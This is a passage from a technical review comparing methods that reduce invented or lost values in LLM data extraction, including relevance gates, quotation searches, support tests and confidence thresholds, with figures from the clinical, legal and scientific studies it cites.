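The lenient gate removed 61% of the unsupported findings without reducing coverage, while the strict gate removed all of them but cut coverage by more than half. For example, a patient might have fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, while an earlier report lists fluid in the lungs and a broken rib. The patient and the report share one of three distinct findings, so the lenient gate keeps the report. The strict gate discards it because of the broken rib, and so loses the correct finding of fluid in the lungs. Moving from the middle gate to the strict one lost about twice as much coverage per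 unsupported finding removed as moving from the lenient gate to the middle one.

The design is partly circular. The gates compared each earlier report with the new patient's own reference report, which contains the answer and would not exist in practice. The strict gate scores zero by definition because it rejects exactly what the researchers count as unsupported. Idoko and colleagues acknowledge both problems. When they replaced the reference report with the model's own reading of the X-ray, coverage fell to 0.16. The simulation therefore shows that a lenient, nearly perfect gate can remove a lot of bad material while losing little good material, but it does not show that a real gate can.

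*SLICE-Mem* (2026) reports a similar loss from a working gate that decides what an AI agent should keep in its memory. Raising the gate's threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 cut the share of conversation turns it kept from 28.1% to 13.3%, and the overall score on later questions fell from 48.5 to 42.1. The score on reasoning questions fell by 14 points. Such questions may need several facts, so a single missing fact could make the answer wrong.

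### What gates tend to miss

Some ways of stating a value are much easier to overlook than "Smoking status: former". No study here breaks down the relevance check's misses by type, so the evidence for the following causes is indirect.

**Values split across sentences or passages.** "She smoked for twenty years" and "She stopped in 2015" together show that the patient is a former smoker. A relevance check applied to one sentence at a time may reject both, because neither alone shows whether she still smokes. Chen and colleagues list this as one of three ways a passage can fall short, and point out that grading passages one by one cannot detect an answer spread over several.

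*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives a rough measure. Its judge model, Microsoft's Phi-4, rejected only 7% of the sets of documents that were supposed to contain the answer. On another dataset, where it was given one passage at a time, it gave a full "yes" to 59% of the passages that people had marked as relevant. The judge could also answer "partial", so many of the other 41% may contain part of the answer, which a gate that accepts only a full "yes" would discard.

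**Implied values.** Joren and colleagues give the example of a text that places a man called Ali in Paris. The reader can't tell from this which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the country must be France. A relevance check that looks for a country's name would reject the text, even though the reader can infer the country from it.

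A relevance check could discard negated values. "No known drug allergies" is a real value for an allergy field, so a model checking whether the note contains information about allergies should output "yes". It could easily output "no" instead, because the patient has no known allergies.

A relevance check might reject "gave up cigarettes when her daughter was born" as a source for smoking status because it contains neither "smoker" nor "former". Han notes that checkers systematically refuse some correct answers because they are phrased unusually. If so, asking the same model again will not recover those answers, and requiring several approvals will discard even more.

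A reader needs the column headings to know that the table row "12 March, 148/92, 71" contains a blood pressure. Software that splits a document into short passages can separate the row from its headings, and the relevance check may then discard it. This risk comes mostly from the splitting, since GPT-4 recognised 98% of the relevant tables in the ChatExtract study when it saw them whole.

*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) reports that a system for extracting relevant quotations from public comments found a smaller share of them as the comments got longer. Models may overlook details in long texts, but some of the human experts also marked very long passages, which lowers the measured share. Sometimes the model never receives the value. For 9 of the 69 materials-science papers in Sharma's audit, the prompt was too long and the software cut off its beginning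 without warning. A relevance check would then correctly report that the value was absent from the text it received, but the system would still lose the value.

### Measuring the miss rate

Gate misses are hard to find by sampling the rejected passages when few passages contain the value. In the worked example with a presence rate of 1%, the gate rejects about 8,915 passages, of which five contain the value. A reviewer who checked 500 of them at random would most likely find none and might conclude that the gate makes no misses. At a presence rate of 50%, a sample of the same size would contain about 26 misses.

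A better method is to collect passages that contain the value and run the relevance check on those. With 200 such passages, a 5% miss rate would produce about ten rejections. Someone has to find the passages by reading whole documents, because a keyword search or the extractor itself would leave out the oddly worded cases that the check is most likely to miss.

The choice of irrelevant passages matters just as much when measuring how often the check accepts passages it should reject. Chen and colleagues found that counting the words shared by question and passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where chance is 0.5. When the unanswerable questions were about the same subject as the passage, the score fell to 0.573. A relevance check for smoking status may score well when tested on notes about sprained ankles and still accept every note that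 mentions the risks of smoking.

Labels can also be wrong, because a set of passages labelled as lacking the answer may contain it. A common shortcut is to apply that label to any set that contains none of the documents annotators marked as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov checked this shortcut with four search methods. According to their main judge, 28% of the sets labelled this way contained the answer with the weakest method and 72% with the strongest, because better searches found the same information in other documents. A test that used these labels would count a gate's correct acceptance of those sets as errors, and a developer who tuned the gate to improve its score would make it reject real values.

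## How does the relevance check compare with checks made after extraction?

A check made after extraction can remove most invented values and lose few real ones. On Italian tax-court judgments, a program that looked up each extracted citation in the source cut the share of invented citations from 11.7% to 0.9% and discarded 3.0% of the valid ones. A reviewer can also inspect the values that such a check rejects, whereas a relevance check leaves only rejected passages to inspect. However, finding the right words in the source doesn't show that they support the value. Nobody appears to have tested the two kinds of check separately on the same data.

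### How an evidence check works

An evidence check has three steps:

1. The model returns a quotation from the source with each value.
2. A program searches the source for the quotation and rejects the value if the quotation is not there.
3. A second test, usually run by another language model, asks whether the quotation supports the value, and rejects the value if it does not.

For the clinic note, the model could support the age with "54-year-old woman" and the blood pressure with "BP today 148/92". If it invented a smoking status of "never" and quoted "denies tobacco use", the program would reject the value because the note does not contain the quoted words.

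A model can also return an invented value with a real quotation. *SafePassage* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Canadian refugee decisions, where models had to extract whether a hearing was public or private. One model returned "Private" and quoted "date(s) of hearing". The phrase is in the document, so the value passes the second step. Only the third step can catch that the phrase is unrelated to who could attend.

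A quotation can also be about the wrong person, as in the earlier example of the husband who smokes. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of the quotations that models give for clinical claims, the judge must mark a claim as unsupported if it applies the quotation's words to a different person, comparison or condition. The judge also has an escape value, because it must either copy the words that justify the claim or report that it found none.

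### Searching the source for a citation

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive general-purpose model, to extract legal issues and their citations from about 330,000 tax-court judgments. Their filter makes no further model calls. It accepts a citation to a law, court decision or official guidance if any of three tests succeeds:

- The text of the citation appears in the judgment, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
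- A program that recognises legal citations gives it the same standard identifier as a citation in the judgment.
- Its number appears in the judgment, with its year within 100 characters.

Two tax-law experts checked the filter on 50 judgments.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Valid citations | 7 | 226 | 233 |

The two that got through were court decisions whose number and year matched a combination in the judgment, but which named the wrong court.

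Twelve of the 31 "invented" citations were in the text, but they were concepts that the model had wrongly labelled as legal principles. A text search alone would have accepted them. The filter caught them because it also compared every supposed principle with a list of 182 that the experts had approved. It caught 17 of the 19 citations that were absent from the judgments.

The filter also can't tell whether the model listed a citation under the right issue. The experts considered only about 73% of the surviving citations relevant to their issue, although most of the others did appear in the judgment. The 0.9% therefore covers only nonexistent citations, and the rate of misplaced ones is much higher.

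### When a text search brings little benefit

Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, found no significant gain from a similar filter, which discarded any number that did not appear in its source report. They extracted two pressure measurements for each of five heart vessels from 1,342 Portuguese reports. Of the 13,420 fields, 86.4% were blank, and every field accepted null.

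The table shows the counts behind this result, estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. They are for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, with no worked examples in the prompt. The reports stated 1,820 values.

| Setting | Values returned for blank fields | Fabrication rate | Stated values returned exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 240 | 2% | 1,510 |
| Free generation and filter | 240 | 2% | 1,500 |
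| Constrained decoding | 760 | 7% | 1,260 |
| Constrained decoding and filter | 220 | 2% | 1,250 |

In free generation, the filter removed almost none of the false values, so nearly all of them must appear somewhere in the report. Many were probably measurements from a different vessel. The filter also discarded about ten correct values where the model had corrected a typo, such as 0.89 where the report had "089".

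With constrained decoding, GPT-OSS returned three times as many false values, and most were nowhere in the report. The filter removed about 70% of these. Recall fell from 80% to 74%, but nearly all the lost values were wrong numbers in the right field. Morgado and colleagues conclude that the filter brought little or no improvement, but this case is an exception. The benefit did not extend to the other models they constrained. Without worked examples, the filter removed only 3% to 12% of the false values from Llama, Mistral and MedGemma.

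These models also performed worse with constrained decoding, but the prompts differed slightly too, so the constraint may not be the only cause. Some published result rows are identical for different models, which suggests copying errors, but the GPT-OSS rows used here are not duplicated.

### How exact should the match be?

If the model had quoted "089" exactly, a search for the quotation would find it in the source and keep the corrected 0.89. But models often tidy up quotations too. Barrow and colleagues found that even the best models failed an exact match 5% to 10% of the time, because they corrected scanning errors, changed capitals or dropped words. Llama 4 Scout altered the quotation for 42% of its values.

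They therefore align each quotation with the document character by character and accept it if at least 60% of the characters in the best-matching stretch agree. This is lenient enough that a quotation whose second half is invented could pass because its first half matches. They reduce the effect of such errors in the next step by judging the document's own wording instead of the model's version.

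Some altered quotations consist entirely of real text. The model used in *GRACE*, a dataset of questions on Canadian law (not the reward design of the same name described earlier), often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and omitted the text between them. An exact search would reject these quotations as fabricated, so the researchers accept a joined quotation if every part occurs in the act.

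This would be riskier with clinic notes. From "She lives with her husband, who smokes", a model could join "She" and "smokes", and both parts would pass. A support test could catch the error only if it was given the omitted words.

### Exact matching on millions of values

In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used a program to search the source for the model's exact quotations. The study covered 10.8 million combinations of a species and a trait, such as a plant's mature size or its toxicity to pets. The model left 37.47% of them empty. The program rejected 9.46% because the quotation was not in the source and 0.09% because the trait or value was not permitted, and it accepted the remaining 52.99%.

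About 15% of the values the model returned therefore failed the quotation search. Without reference answers, it is unclear how many of these were invented and how many were correct but had an altered quotation. The high share of empty cells also does not show how many real values the model omitted.

The program did not test whether the quotations supported the values. Wang checked 100 accepted values by hand and judged that the quotations supported all of them. This result is encouraging, but Wang also built the pipeline, and the sample excluded safety-critical traits such as toxicity.

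The search may not have worked as described. When Wang repeated it on the stored values, 9.9% of the quotations failed, although the program should already have rejected them. Wang attributes the failures to quotations from another part of the record and to the way the database stores quotation marks, but the first explanation can account for fewer than half of them. A matching quotation is also only as reliable as its source, and here another language model had written the species descriptions.

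### Testing whether the quotation supports the value

Barrow and colleagues compared several support tests on values that nine models had extracted from the refugee decisions. People had labelled 1,500 of the values, and the researchers used up to 500 of those labels to train small models to test for support.

| Support test | Unsupported values caught | Rejected values that were really unsupported |
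|---|---|---|
| Small model without task-specific training | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 88% |
| Small model trained on human labels | 72% | 95% |
| Small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, then human labels | 86% | 93% |

For every 100 unsupported values in this test, the best model caught 86 and wrongly rejected about seven supported ones. The share of supported values it wrongly rejected depends on how common unsupported values were. If a fifth of the values in the test were unsupported, the model would have wrongly rejected 1.7% of the supported ones.

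The 500 human labels took about two hours to produce. Running the trained model costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per value, compared with about 0.2 cents for GPT-4.1. However, the labels covered a fixed set of fields, such as hearing dates and judges' names, so a hospital would need labels for its own fields. A current general-purpose model would probably do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025.

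Having the extracting model check its own answer within the same prompt takes less compute. In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), adding this step raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.94 for one field, symptom onset. The improvement could come from fewer invented values, fewer omissions or both. However, the models that Jin and colleagues tested were much more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

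### Confidence thresholds

Another approach is to discard values the model seems unsure about. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, tried this on disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings. They scored each extracted value by the lowest probability the model had assigned to any of its tokens. No threshold separated right values from wrong ones, because some correct values had very low scores and some wrong ones had high scores. They concluded that the method was insufficient on its own.

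Token probabilities can be a misleading sign of whether a value is correct. A long value has more tokens, and so more chances for one of them to have a low probability, which means a correct sum of money may look less certain than an invented "never". Constrained decoding can also make a guess look confident if the system records its probability after masking the disallowed tokens.

The models that Vargas and colleagues tested are old. Fine-tuning one of them, LLaMA-2 7B, improved its performance by 48 percentage points on passages that lacked the requested value, far more than a threshold could have.

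A model can also state its confidence in words. Wang's model labelled 82% of its accepted values "high" confidence and the rest "medium", but Wang did not test whether the "high" values were more often correct. The error rate of a threshold based on these labels is therefore unknown.

### Sending doubtful values to a person

A system can use a threshold to choose which values a person reviews instead of which ones it deletes. In *BatteryLake*, Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026) designed such a system to collect details of battery experiments, such as a cell's chemistry and capacity. The model must quote the source for each value or leave the field blank, and it may not guess the chemistry from a dataset's name. If a program cannot find the quotation on the dataset's web page, it blanks the field and the model tries again with the accompanying research paper. A person then reviews low-confidence values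 and conflicts between the two sources.

Suppose the system accepts 80% of values without individual review and 2% of those are wrong. Then 1.6% of all values are undetected errors, and a person still has to review the other 20% of values. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a value would reduce the errors only if the model's confidence were a useful predictor of whether its values were correct.

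Zhu and colleagues report no measured error rates for BatteryLake's extraction, so the design is sensible but there is no evidence of how well it works. They define an extraction as valid only if the quotation supports the value, but the automatic check tests only whether the quotation exists. An error like pairing "Private" with "date(s) of hearing" could therefore escape individual review if the model was confident.

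### An instruction, a filter or both

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with a filter that blocks unsupported output. The paper calls the filter a gate, but it works after the model has answered, unlike a relevance gate. It averages three numbers between 0 and 1:

- how far three separate answers to the question agree;
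- how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded;
- what share of the answer's words appear in the source.

The filter blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. It requires at least four answers per question, so it uses the most computation of the checks here for a single value.

The main test had 50 questions, and the supplied text contained the answers to ten of them. For the other 40, the evidence was missing, contradictory or related to the question without answering it, and some of these questions came with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of all questions that each model either answered wrongly or answered when it should have abstained.

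| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined one of the ten answerable questions when Hintsanen used the instruction, with or without the filter. The filter alone blocked none, but with only ten questions, that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 28%.

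The filter did worst when sources contradicted each other, missing seven of ten errors for both GPT-4o models. The models chose one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the filter treated that consistency as a sign of support. The filter also helped little when the text was related to the question but didn't contain the answer, which is the case most like a blank field. Of the ten questions of this kind, GPT-4o-mini answered three without a safeguard, two with the filter and none with the instruction.

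Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism is enough alone. The results on the 50 questions barely support this, because adding the filter to the instruction made no difference for the GPT-4o models and prevented one error for GPT-3.5. The filter made a larger difference in a second test, with 100 questions and no source text, where GPT-3.5 abstained on 62 questions with the instruction and on all 100 with the filter.

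But every question in that test required abstention, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The share of the answer's words found in the source was zero by definition, so it was much harder for any answer to pass. The instruction is still worth trying first because it needs no extra model calls, though in a schema it also needs an escape value.

### What each check catches and costs

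The table compares the approaches, but its figures come from different tasks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the checks. For instance, a court citation with a number and a year is much easier to look up than a smoking status.

| Check | Catches | Lets through | Real values lost | Extra model calls | What a reviewer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance gate | Passages that do not state the value | Misleading passages | About 1% in ChatExtract, 10–20% in the Munich system | One per passage and field | The passage only |
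| Text search | Values or quotations absent from the source | Real text that does not support the value | 3% of court citations | None | The value and any quotation |
| Support test | Real quotations that do not support the value | 14% of unsupported values in refugee decisions | About 7 for every 100 unsupported values there | One per returned value | The value and quotation |
| Confidence threshold | Values the model is unsure of | Confident inventions | Correct values with low confidence | None if probabilities are available | The value |
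| Instruction to abstain | Gaps that the model notices | Gaps that it does not notice | One of ten answerable questions for two models | None | The source only |

On a long form, checking relevance before extraction can take many more calls than checking values afterward. The 134-item emergency form has about five stated values per note. At the illustrative error rates from the previous section, checking the relevance of each field separately takes 134 calls, and extracting the fields that pass takes about 18 more, for a total of about 152. Extracting the whole form in one prompt would return about 11 values, and checking the support for each would bring the total to about 12 calls. Checking the relevance of all the fields in one prompt would remove most of this difference.

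An evidence check also makes wrongly rejected values easier to find. In the worked example with 10,000 passages and a presence rate of 1%, the gate rejects about 8,915 passages, five of which contain the value. Without a gate, the extractor returns about 590 values, so a reviewer would have at most that many rejections to inspect, each with its quotation. A reviewer who sees the rejected value 0.89 beside the quotation "FFR 089" can restore it in seconds.

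A rejected value can be recovered only if the system keeps it. Wang stores the model's full responses so that others can repeat the checks, while Piccioli and colleagues remove rejected citations from the output. Neither a relevance check before extraction nor an evidence check after it can recover a value that the extractor left blank.

### Tests on the same data

Polak and Morgan tested ChatExtract's follow-up questions only together with its relevance check, so their results show what checking after extraction adds to a relevance check, but not whether it could replace one.

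*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) has a similar limit because it does not compare its earlier and later checks as alternatives. Its method first decides whether a relation exists between two terms in a scientific text, then reviews those decisions for consistency. The researchers found that removing the review made the results worse.

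A relevance check can also come between finding a quotation and extracting a value. In *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025), one model selects sentences about a social factor, and another judges whether each sentence is relevant before the later steps use it. A reviewer can then see the rejected sentence, but not a proposed value.

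A study comparing the two checks directly would run the same extractor on the same documents four times: with no check, with only a relevance check before extraction, with only an evidence check after it, and with both. It would need to count invented values and lost values separately in each run, and to include enough documents that state the value to measure how often it is lost.
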